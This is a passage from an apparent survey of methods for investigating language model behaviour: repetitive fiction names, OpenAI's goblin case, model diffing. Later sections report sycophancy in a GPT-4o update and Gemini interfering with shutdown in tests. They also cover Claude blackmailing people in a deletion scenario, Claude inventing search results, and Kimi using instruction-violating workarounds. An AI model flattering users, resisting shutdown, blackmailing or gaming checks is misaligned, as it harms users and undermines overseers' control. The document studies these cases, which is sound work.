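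The column for Olmo alone suggests that frequency may still have some influence. Among the three names, Elara is the most common in the post-training fiction, followed by Elias and Mara. Olmo's output has the same order with much wider gaps: Elara is twice as common as Elias in the data and more than seven times as common in the output. Training could have exaggerated a preference already in the data, though three names will fall into the same order by chance one time in six. The pattern also doesn't hold for the words that aren't names. "Mayor" is nearly three times as common as "lighthouse" in the post-training fiction, but Olmo writes "lighthouse" seven times as often as "mayor". "Conductor" is less common in Olmo's output than in its training data.

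Frequency in the post-training data could still explain the lighthouse if core words are common in answers to bare requests like "Write a story". Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction or adult material, which presumably answered requests for exactly that. If about 3,500 of the 78,958 stories answered bare requests, and nearly all the stories with core words were among them, a model that imitated its data faithfully would produce core words at roughly the observed rate. Hamilton and Mimno did find lighthouse stories concentrated in topics of generic fiction, but they did not sort the stories by request.

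Another reason the 8.0 per cent for the DPO stage is hard to interpret is that the study counted only the accepted answer in each pair. This stage pushed Olmo towards the core words if the rejected answers contain fewer of them than the accepted answers, and away from them if the rejected answers contain more.

Hamilton and Mimno speculate that safety training is responsible. Much of the fiction in the post-training data features copyrighted characters or sexual content, and a model that has learned to avoid both may fall back on the most innocuous stories it has seen, such as those about a lonely lighthouse keeper. They leave this for future work. A first test would be to collect stories from Olmo's public checkpoints before and after each stage of post-training, though repeating the training without the suspect examples would be a better one. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*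 (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) calls the tracing an "end-to-end attribution" of the pattern to its source documents. This is too strong, because the tracing located documents that contain the words, but nobody has shown that removing those documents would change what the model writes.

### WildChat and the press

Several news reports connected the lighthouse stories with WildChat, a public collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT that developers have since reused as training data. Gizmodo's *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named 'Elias Thorne'?* (2026) named WildChat as a possible source. The article also misread the paper's figure of 66.6 per cent, reporting that "Elias the lighthouse keeper" appears in two-thirds of the stories. The figure is the share of stories that contain at least one of the words "lighthouse", "Elias" and "keeper".

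Hamilton himself proposed the WildChat explanation, in an email reported in Cole (2026), *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'*. He said that 166 WildChat conversations contain the name "Elias", that models trained on them copied the style, and that developers then used those models to generate newer training sets. This process, which he compared to a virus, would explain why models from different companies have the same habit.

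The paper's breakdown by source gives this only limited support. Core words appear in 2.6 per cent of stories derived from WildChat, one of the lowest shares, against 20.4 per cent of those from a set of exercises in following several instructions at once. But WildChat accounts for more than 59,000 stories, about three-quarters of the total. By the paper's count, 1,803 of these contain a core word, which is 59 per cent of all stories with core words. (The 2.6 per cent share implies about 1,540, which would still be half.) WildChat supplies most of the lighthouse stories because of its volume, although a story from it is less likely than average to be one.

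The name is also rare in WildChat itself. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Walsh, 2026) examined over 500,000 of WildChat's English conversations and found that more than a third involve fiction. Hamilton's 166 conversations are therefore at most about one in a thousand of those involving fiction. If the habit began in WildChat, later rounds of training must have amplified it several hundredfold, and that amplification needs explaining.

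### What happens when the favourite names are forbidden

Bare requests are only one kind of prompt. Mozo Quesada and colleagues asked 20 models, counting variants of ten, for stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Each request came with five pictograms that the story had to include in a given order. They measured concentration as the probability that two characters picked at random have the same name. If there are $N$ characters and name $i$ belongs to $c_i$ of them, this is

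$$SR = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i - 1)}{N(N - 1)}.$$

If four of ten characters are called Elara and the rest all have different names, the chance that two characters picked at random share a name is $(4 \times 3)/(10 \times 9)$, or 0.13. The average across 19 of the models was 0.073, about the same as if names were drawn at random from 14 equally common ones. This average excludes Llama 3.3 70B, which gave its characters proper names in only 12 per cent of stories.

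The researchers then gave each model a list of its own 20 favourite names and told it not to use them. Concentration on the old favourites fell from 0.070 to 0.002, but concentration on other names rose to 0.014. Gemma, an open model from Google, switched to "Hemlock". Llama, which had hardly named any characters before, began naming them when given the list, calling 78 Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine. The paper calls this a balloon effect, because suppressing some names increases the use of others. The increase was much smaller than the decrease, though, and total concentration still fell by more than three-quarters. The names also became less plausible. In English, the share of characters whose first name appears in the American register of given names dropped from 52 to 20 per cent.

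A vaguer instruction to avoid clichéd names did not help. Concentration rose in 13 of the 20 models, although the average change was not statistically significant.

Having the model write the story with placeholders, then propose five sets of names with a probability for each, worked far better. A program drew one of the sets, and concentration fell by 89 per cent, to 0.008, without a list of forbidden names. When the program also rejected names that had already become common, concentration fell to 0.004. These models evidently can produce a wide range of names. They settle on a lighthouse keeper called Elias when they have to make one choice at a time with nothing to guide it, so a report of such a habit should always include the prompts.

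### Choosing the reference

The same study compared the names with birth registers. In French, Leo was the most common name in both the stories and the register, but 16.6 per cent of the generated characters had it, compared with 0.7 per cent of newborns. Novelists do not choose names as parents do, so a register cannot establish a normal rate for fiction.

The result of comparing model output with human writing can depend heavily on which human texts are used. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) counted a figure of speech that readers often take for a sign of machine writing, in which a writer denies one description in order to replace it with a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey." The counts covered texts from three sizes of Claude and human texts of the same genres. In speeches, the models used it 33.5 times per 10,000 words and the human speakers 14.9 times.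 In informal answers to questions, the models used it 1.3 times and people 8.2 times, so a single rate for all genres would have hidden both differences.

These results are tentative. The samples are small, with 17 to 21 stretches of model text in each of those genres, and neither difference would remain significant after correcting for tests across seven genres. The detector may also be less accurate on human text than on machine text, a problem for any study comparing models with people. When Boggia checked an Italian version by hand, 82 per cent of its hits in machine text were genuine, but only 17 per cent of those in human text were, because people mostly use "not" and "but" together for ordinary reasons. If the English version has a similar fault, it overstates the human rate, and the models' excess in speeches is larger than it appears.

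### Finding differences that nobody listed

In the methods described so far, people chose what to count, even if only in general terms such as names and places. *So What's the Vibe?* (Dunlap, 2026), a Berkeley dissertation, describes tools that propose which differences to look for. In each tool, one model suggests hypotheses from a sample of output and another checks them on more output.

VisDiff describes differences between two sets of images. One model captions each image, and GPT-4 reads a random sample of captions from both sets and proposes differences, such as "people practising yoga". CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, then scores every image against each proposal. A proposal ranks highly if a random image from the first set usually fits it better than a random image from the second.

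Dunlap tested VisDiff, which proposes and ranks descriptions of how two sets of images differ, on pairs of sets with a known difference. One pair showed people practising yoga and people meditating. When the proposals came from captions, the five highest-ranked descriptions all named the right difference. When they came directly from the images, the top two did. Proposals based on numerical image features missed it. Dunlap also used VisDiff to compare two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on the same prompts. Version 2 more often produced vivid contrasting colours and put artworks in frames or on stands.

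A description like that averages over all the prompts, while two generators may differ only on some of them. CompCon looks for both the visual difference and the prompts that bring it out. A model that handles images and text first lists things that appear in one generator's pictures but not in the other's. For each, a language model drafts a description of the prompts where this happens and writes new prompts to fit it. Both generators draw pictures for the new prompts, and CompCon checks how often the difference appears, then revises the description to make it appear more often. The result is what Holtzman and colleagues call a behaviour, a rule that predicts a property of the output from the input, and CompCon tests it on prompts other than those that suggested it.

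To validate CompCon, Dunlap needed cases with a known answer. A language model wrote pairs of prompts in which only one prompt explicitly mentioned a certain visual attribute, and a single generator drew both. Dunlap then treated the two batches of pictures as if they came from different generators, so the cause of the difference between them was known. When comparing real generators, CompCon found that PixArt adds wet streets to pictures when the prompt is about desolation or negative emotions in cities. It also found an age bias in PixArt's pictures of traditional professions and a racial bias in Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures of people who work in the media.

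VibeCheck does something similar for text and also studies what people like. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from each of two models, and records of which answer a person preferred. A "vibe" is an axis such as formal to friendly. Several language models judge each pair, scoring it 1 if the first answer is higher on the axis than the second, −1 if it is lower and 0 if they are level. VibeCheck uses these scores to measure how well the axis separates the two models and whether it predicts people's choices.

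VibeCheck compared Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models. Llama was funnier, used more formatting and examples, and commented much less on ethics, and all of these traits were associated with being preferred. The link between style and preference varied by task, with humour and expressed emotion associated with winning in writing tasks but with losing in science and mathematics. These correlations do not show that adding humour to an answer would win it more votes. The method also relies on language models as judges, so it misses differences they fail to notice.

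The dissertation's last tool replaces the judges' reading with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder belongs to a separate "reader" model, which processes each text and records the strongest activation of every feature. A researcher can then look for features that are more common in one model's output than in another's. When language models checked how often the proposed differences occurred, those from this method were larger than those a language model had proposed after reading the texts.

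### Shared habits and individual fingerprints

Hamilton said of language models that "they all tend to write the exact same one", in *Cornell study finds AI stories repeatedly return to lighthouses and Elias* (2026). The eleven words largely support his claim, since almost all of them occur in the output of all four models, but their rates per million words differ greatly from model to model.

| Model | Elias | Mara | Elara | lighthouse |
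|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 48 | 3 | 9,012 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 10,752 | 0.5 | 153 | 3,868 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 899 | 10,718 | 110 | 1,328 |
| Olmo 7B Thinking | 893 | 85 | 6,626 | 1,959 |

A few dozen stories from one of these models are enough to identify it. The name Elias suggests Gemini, Mara suggests GPT and Elara suggests Olmo, while Claude writes about lighthouses and rarely uses any of the three names. The models share a common stock of characters and places but differ in which ones they use most often.

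Mozo Quesada and colleagues also found similarities beyond names when they counted the four-word phrases that begin sentences. The most common Spanish phrase for turning a story in a new direction appeared in the output of all 20 models, and the most common French one appeared in the output of 19. They cite *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) for the broader finding that different models give similar answers to open-ended questions. Shared training data, including text that one company's model generated and another company trained on, is an obvious possible cause. Similar training methods or similar tastes among raters could also explain the similarity, and researchers cannot tell these causes apart from output alone.

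In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) used models' individual preferences to recognise them from their text. They asked nine versions of Claude, ten of GPT and one of Gemini to invent experts, with 30 prompts for each kind of request. When asked for a single expert, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced "Aris Thorne" 93 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 produced "Elena Vasquez" 66 per cent of the time, and the GPT versions favoured "Elara Voss", producing it up to 23 per cent of the time.

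How much such a name reveals depends on the alternatives. Suppose that an invented biography of Elena Vasquez is equally likely in advance to come from Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.7, which used the name in 66, 30 and 10 per cent of their answers. The probability that Sonnet 4 wrote it is then

$$\frac{0.66}{0.66 + 0.30 + 0.10} \approx 0.62.$$

The name is good evidence that Claude wrote a text, but weaker evidence that a particular version did. The rates are rough, because with 30 prompts a measured 66 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 49 to 81 per cent. A text without a telltale name provides no such evidence.

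Names also come in pairs, such as Elena Vasquez with Marcus Chen, more often than chance would produce, but Brzozowski and Chung's counts do not support their claim that this happens far more often. Over all nine versions of Claude, the pair appeared 26 times, against about 13 expected if the names were chosen independently. When asked for two characters, Sonnet 4 used Elena in 60 per cent of its answers and Marcus in 30 per cent, so independent choices would put them together in 18 per cent. They appeared together in 23 per cent, which for 30 prompts is a difference of one or two answers.

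The researchers also looked for the names on Zenodo, a repository where anyone can deposit research papers. They searched for two journals that do not exist and found 1,655 papers claiming to have appeared in them. Nearly all were registered in March and April 2026 but given false earlier dates. The most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers. Because the search was by journal, this is better evidence than a search for her name would have been, although the researchers had first found the two journal titles in papers by these invented authors. The result suggests that the name is a useful sign of machine-written text, but it does not confirm which model wrote the papers, because the true source is unknown.

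Names are also easy to change. Brzozowski warned in 404 Media's *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* that identification may become less accurate as text containing the names enters other models' training data. Plot habits may last longer. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind found that ChatGPT overuses dream sequences and Gemini describes its characters at length, according to 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*.

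### Sampling settings and changing versions

How often each output appears also depends on the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a lower temperature makes the most likely outputs even more likely. If a model gives three names probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The probability that two stories use the same name rises from 0.38 to 0.50, with no change in the weights. Brzozowski and Chung set the temperature to 1 for all their models. Hamilton and Mimno do not report theirs, so temperature could explain part of any difference between their rates and those in other studies.

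The version of a model matters at least as much. In the single-expert test, the name "Elena Vasquez" fell from 66 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4 to 6 per cent in Sonnet 4.5, both of which Anthropic released in 2025. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the decline to Anthropic actively suppressing the name. But new training data could have caused it by accident, and the name was back at 30 per cent in Opus 4.5 two months later.

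They could make this comparison because Anthropic dates many of its model versions and keeps them available. Researchers who use an undated commercial service can't be sure of returning to the same model. Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected their stories between May and July 2026, and the companies have since updated the hosted models. The researchers therefore treat their published collection of stories, rather than the models, as the definitive record. Anyone can still repeat the experiment on the open-weight models, but a different result from the hosted ones could mean either that the original count was wrong or that the model had changed.

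## Investigations of live systems and single incidents

Hamilton and Mimno chose their prompts first and then looked for recurring patterns in the answers. When a chatbot has millions of users, they often notice a pattern first, and the company then looks for the cause. The resulting case report covers the whole live system, not just the model, and usually concerns a change that has already happened.

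### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such investigation from the first complaints to the repair. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175 per cent more often than before the release, and "gremlin" 52 per cent more often. "Goblin" was still a rare word in its responses, and OpenAI was not especially alarmed.

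Identifying a verbal tic requires checking how a word is used as well as how often. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need", so "goblin" in an answer about a fantasy game would not qualify. OpenAI made a similar distinction when it later looked for related words, classing "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics but finding that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

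With GPT-5.4, a few months later, the creatures became more common still. OpenAI searched its production traffic and found them mostly in replies to users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Selecting it gave the model a system prompt (a standing instruction that the user doesn't see) to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives

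$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78,$$

so a Nerdy reply contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblins as any other reply. If few replies used the word twice, a Nerdy reply was also about 78 times as likely to mention one. The ratio doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the users, since people who choose a personality called Nerdy may also be more inclined to bring up goblins themselves. OpenAI thought that the prompt explained the habit only in part.

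The company had also used reinforcement learning to train its models to adopt these personalities, and the investigators suspected that this training was responsible. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs containing either word in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

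Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks happen both to call for goblins and to earn high scores. It doesn't isolate the effect of the word, because an answer that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the same answers again would show whether the word itself raised the score. The habit could grow even if it didn't, because reinforcement learning makes a highly scored answer more likely as a whole, including any words that contributed nothing to the score.

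OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence behind the 76.2 per cent is. The figure could mean 16 out of 21 datasets, for instance. A reward with no preference would favour the creatures in at least 16 of 21 datasets about once in 75 audits, and a chance result is more likely here because the investigators picked this reward for standing out from others. With several hundred datasets, chance would not be a plausible explanation.

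The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without that prompt. OpenAI therefore tracked the rate of creature words during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, and the company concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. One would expect a parallel rise if that happened, but also if some other part of the training had encouraged mentions of goblins everywhere. The audit makes the Nerdy reward the more likely cause, but retraining the model without that reward would be a more direct test, and OpenAI doesn't report one.

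OpenAI also proposed a feedback loop through model-written training data, like the one Hamilton suggested for "Elias". A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. The loop was therefore possible, though the search didn't measure how much it contributed.

| Finding | Kind of evidence | What OpenAI needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Goblin" rose by 175 per cent after GPT-5.1 | Observation | Usage data from before and after the release |
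| Nerdy gave 2.5 per cent of responses and 66.7 per cent of mentions | Observation | Records of which personality produced each response |
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | Controlled comparison (same task) | Training outputs and their scores |
| Mentions rose with and without the Nerdy prompt | Controlled comparison (prompt on or off) | Outputs from successive points in training |
| The habit spread from the Nerdy training | Inference | The findings above |
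| Fine-tuning on model outputs reinforced it | Inference | A search of the fine-tuning data |

After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. This drop is evidence about the prompt's effect but doesn't test the reward's, because retiring a personality changes the model's instructions, not its weights. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

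OpenAI resorted to instructing Codex not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without it, so anyone can test what the instruction does.

Outsiders could have sampled GPT-5.1 and its predecessor and noticed the goblins, or switched the Nerdy personality on and off. They could have done little else in this investigation because they had no access to the traffic, the rewards or the training outputs. In July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed that independent researchers investigate serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants these researchers to be able to run the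 models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally they would also see what happens when developers leave parts of the data out of training.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

A year before the goblin report, OpenAI had to explain a more serious change. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

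OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short and blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, called it "relatively thin". He much preferred the longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage.

OpenAI's update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The click-based reward probably added to the sycophancy, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

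The rollback is good evidence that the update caused the sycophancy, but it doesn't show which part of the update was responsible. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, so those earlier results are little help. To identify the cause, the company would have had to train versions with different combinations of the changes and measure sycophancy in each. Three changes give eight combinations, including the one with no changes, and ten give 1,024. OpenAI reported no such comparison and called its explanation an early assessment.

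Controlled studies make the explanation more plausible. Wu and colleagues review an experiment on five earlier models in which answers that matched a user's stated view often received higher preference ratings. In another experiment, researchers trained five models to sound warmer, and their error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. Neither experiment shows what happened in this update.

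OpenAI acknowledged that its checks had missed the model's sycophancy. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experts who test each model by hand said that it felt slightly off, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released the new version anyway and later said that this was the wrong decision.

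The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it compared models partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the update had trained the model to earn favourable ones. Sycophancy is also harder to count than mentions of goblins. Wu and colleagues point out that measuring it requires comparing what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted, which a list of flattering phrases can't do. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behavioural problems could block a release even when the A/B results looked good.

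### Apparent self-preservation in Gemini

Another investigation from 2025 concerned a model's motive. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had given models a series of maths problems in a simulated computer environment. Partway through, the models received a message that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. Some models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation.

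In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda considered a more mundane explanation, that Gemini had been told both to solve the problems and to accept the shutdown, and could not do both. They began by reading the reasoning that Gemini wrote before it acted. Whenever Gemini had been warned about the shutdown in advance and still failed to comply, it had written that it needed to finish the task or at least save its work so far.

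Written reasoning can suggest a cause without establishing it, so the researchers also changed the situation and ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown may come and that Gemini must allow it | 84% |
| Clear statement that the shutdown instruction takes precedence over all others | 100% |
| The same statement, plus notice that a newer model will replace Gemini, which will be wiped | 100% |
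| Shutdown requested only after the maths task is complete | 100% |

A strong drive for self-preservation should have produced some resistance in the last two versions. It would have given Gemini more reason to resist when it faced being wiped, and still some reason when the task was already complete. If conflicting instructions caused the resistance, it should have disappeared both when the researchers settled the conflict and when they removed it, and it did. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each.

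The researchers counted any action other than immediate compliance as a failure, even a brief look at the files, so the 7 per cent in the first version does not mean that Gemini resisted in the other 93 per cent. They had also noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently because it took this to be the way to accept a shutdown. Their clearer instructions therefore told it to keep asking for the next problem and also stated which instruction took priority, so the rise from 84 to 100 per cent is not purely the effect of settling the priority.

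A perfect record in 1,000 runs also does not prove that the true failure rate is zero. If Gemini failed with probability $p$ on each run, it would get through all of them with probability $(1-p)^{1000}$, which is 5 per cent when $p$ is about 0.003. The result is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to roughly three in a thousand. The researchers expected that resistance might reappear in a modified environment or a much larger sample.

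Gemini may not have treated the threat as real, either. In the runs where it failed to comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle 33 per cent of the time without an advance warning and 89 per cent of the time with one. When a model's reasoning treats a shutdown as a possible puzzle, its compliance or resistance is weak evidence of how it would behave in a real shutdown.

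A reader of the report objected on different grounds, arguing that almost any goal gives an AI system some reason to avoid being shut down, because it can't finish its work afterwards. Gemini might have followed that logic and simply given more weight to a clear order. In that case the new wording would have hidden the worrying reasoning, and developers can't write an order for every such situation. A reply in the same discussion said that a model may resist because shutdown would interrupt its current task, or because it has acquired a general tendency to preserve itself. The experiment fits the first explanation and gives no reason to add the second, though it doesn't rule it out. The reader's concern still stands, since a capable agent with a long task could also cause harm by resisting shutdown only to finish that task.

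### Scheming or confused

Google DeepMind's interpretability team later described the Gemini inquiry as a first attempt at a "science of misalignment". If a model does something harmful, such as putting a security flaw into monitoring code, investigators should be able to determine whether it was scheming (knowingly working against its developers) or confused. A clearer instruction may be enough to fix confusion, but scheming would call for a much more drastic response. Nanda argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that nobody will respond properly without a rigorous case for what happened and why.

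Investigators of a single incident need only gather enough evidence for or against one explanation of it, which is a narrower aim than proving that a model is safe. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026) calls this work "model forensics". It classes an action as misaligned if the system knew that the action violated the user's intent and went ahead, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it.

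The same article lists ten alarming cases for which researchers found more benign explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results when the real ones contained defamatory claims about its developer, Anthropic. The model appeared to be deceiving on the company's behalf, but it had treated the planted claims as an attack on itself and had learned in training to ignore such attacks. In another, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in a test scenario that threatened it with deletion. When researchers removed a line telling it to consider what the situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals, the rate of blackmail fell from 86 to 18 per cent. The line evidently had a large effect, but 18 per cent is still a high rate. The ten cases can't show how often alarming behaviour is innocent, because they were chosen to illustrate that it can be.

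An investigation of this kind can also confirm an unflattering explanation. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had to add an automatic code check to a software library that already contained many errors. In 13 per cent of runs, it used a workaround that violated its instructions to get its change accepted, and in its reasoning it often mentioned how much work fixing the errors would take. The investigators called this laziness and tested that explanation. As it predicted, the workarounds became steadily rarer when they reduced the number of errors. Kimi also never recommended leaving the errors alone when asked about the same situation in the third person, which it should sometimes have done if it had misunderstood the task.

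The investigators then looked for signs that Kimi knew its developer would disapprove of its workarounds. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and it was no more likely to choose a narrow review after a workaround than after honest work. They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They added that Kimi might have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice.

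Outside evaluators now reconstruct agents' motives after real security incidents too, as in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### What one case can establish

A single well-investigated case can identify a cause of one model's behaviour in one setting, and can also refute a general claim. The GPT-4o case shows that an update can pass its evaluations and please its test users and still be unfit for release. Gemini's resistance to shutdown disappeared under clearer instructions, so such resistance doesn't by itself show that a model has a drive to survive.

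A single case can't establish how often the same behaviour occurs elsewhere. In Palisade's later study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), thirteen models resisted shutdown at substantially different rates across more than 100,000 trials. Their behaviour also depended on the wording and position of the instruction to allow shutdown. Models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, where developers put their standing rules, than in the user's message. Palisade had also found that clearer instructions did not always end the resistance. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own environment, that wording worked less well than Google DeepMind's had. The 100 per cent result therefore depends on the particular instructions as much as on Gemini.

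User complaints are no better as a measure of frequency. Wu and colleagues collected public discussions of chatbots' habits but declined to estimate prevalence from them, because nobody knows how many conversations passed without a complaint. Published investigations are also a selective sample, since a behaviour has to be striking enough for someone to pursue it and the company has to decide to publish what it found. That decision was probably easier in the goblin case because the behaviour was funny and did little harm.

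Live systems can also change before anyone repeats an investigation. For example, Wu and colleagues record that on 25 September 2026 Xiaomi replaced the model behind its MiMo-V2.6-Pro service with one less prone to repetition and kept the name. For agents, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends saving at least the full message history and a copy of the files. These may still not be enough to repeat the investigation if the agent used outside services, because their responses can change.

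OpenAI concluded more broadly from the goblin case that a model may carry a habit rewarded under one prompt into conversations without that prompt. The case is good evidence that this can happen. To learn how often it does, researchers would have to reward different habits under a single prompt in several models, compare them with matching models trained without the reward, and count how many of the habits appear when the prompt is absent.

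## Comparing a model with its base by subtraction

Developers rarely train a second model just to test one suspected cause, such as the Nerdy reward. But they usually keep the model from before the latest round of training, and they often publish it for open-weight models. This base model has the same architecture, pretraining data and earlier training as the fine-tuned model, so any differences between them come from the last round.

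Subtraction measures the combined effect of all the changes made in a training round, so subtracting the old GPT-4o from the sycophantic one would not have shown which change caused the sycophancy.

Anthropic compares model diffing to the "diff" tools of software engineering. A programmer approving an update to a million lines of code reads only the 50 lines that changed. The analogy is loose because fine-tuning typically makes small changes to a large share of a model's weights, and a reader can't interpret any of them. Subtraction therefore gives a very long list of small numbers that is hard to put into words. Researchers have tried to describe such differences in activations, logits and weights.

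### Activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they take the activations halfway through the layers, subtract the base model's from the fine-tuned model's, and average the result over all the texts:

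$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_n) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x_n)\right)$$

Here $j$ is the position of the token and $N$ is 10,000. The subtraction makes sense because the fine-tuned model started from the base model's weights, so a given direction represents roughly the same thing in both. For models without a common origin, researchers need something like a crosscoder, which learns a shared dictionary of features.

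Averaging keeps the part of the change that is the same on every text. In the toy model with two activations, the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ stood for emphasis. If fine-tuning shifts the activation by $(0.9, 0.6)$ on one text and by $(0.3, 1.0)$ on another, the average shift is $(0.6, 0.8)$, so the model has become more emphatic in general. A change that appears only on rare inputs would barely affect the average.

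The researchers call their method the Activation Difference Lens, and they read the average difference in three ways. With the logit lens, they treat it as the final state of the residual stream and compute which tokens it would make more likely. With Patchscope, they insert it at the last position of a prompt in which each word is followed by itself, and record which token the model predicts there. They also steer the fine-tuned model with the difference while it answers everyday requests, using the highest strength that still gives coherent text.

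Patchscope returned "Culinary", "masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science" for a small Gemma model that had learned false facts about baking cakes. A Qwen model had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included "a cozy cat coffee".

These were two of 33 model organisms, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, which a language model wrote as though the facts were true. Six had trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, which also made them misaligned more generally. Six played a guessing game about a secret word, and the last was the model with a preference for cats. At the most informative position, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 Patchscope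 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model and the type of training.

To test whether this information is useful, the researchers gave it to an investigator agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been trained on. Other agents received only ordinary answers from the models. A grader that had the correct answer scored each agent's description from 1 to 5. For the false-fact models, a description needed the right general topic to score 2 and specific facts to score higher.

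| What the agent received | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An agent that had the lens results but could not send any prompts did better than one that could send 50. The first agent usually found the topic, but it found the details much less often.

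In another test, the researchers subtracted the pretrained model instead of the chat model. The difference then included the effects of all the developer's chat training as well as the training on false facts, but the agent did about as well as before. The short, narrow training on false facts had a stronger effect on the difference than the broad chat training before it.

### Why the traces are so easy to read

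Minder and colleagues regard that last result as a warning about model organisms. The documents in a narrow fine-tuning set all concern the same subject, so a model can reduce its training error by representing that subject whatever the input. This is a form of overfitting.

They tested this explanation by resetting the fine-tuned model's activations to the base model's values along the direction $\bar{\delta}$ and leaving everything else alone:

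$$\tilde{h} = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar{\delta}\,\bar{\delta}^{T}}{\|\bar{\delta}\|^2}$$

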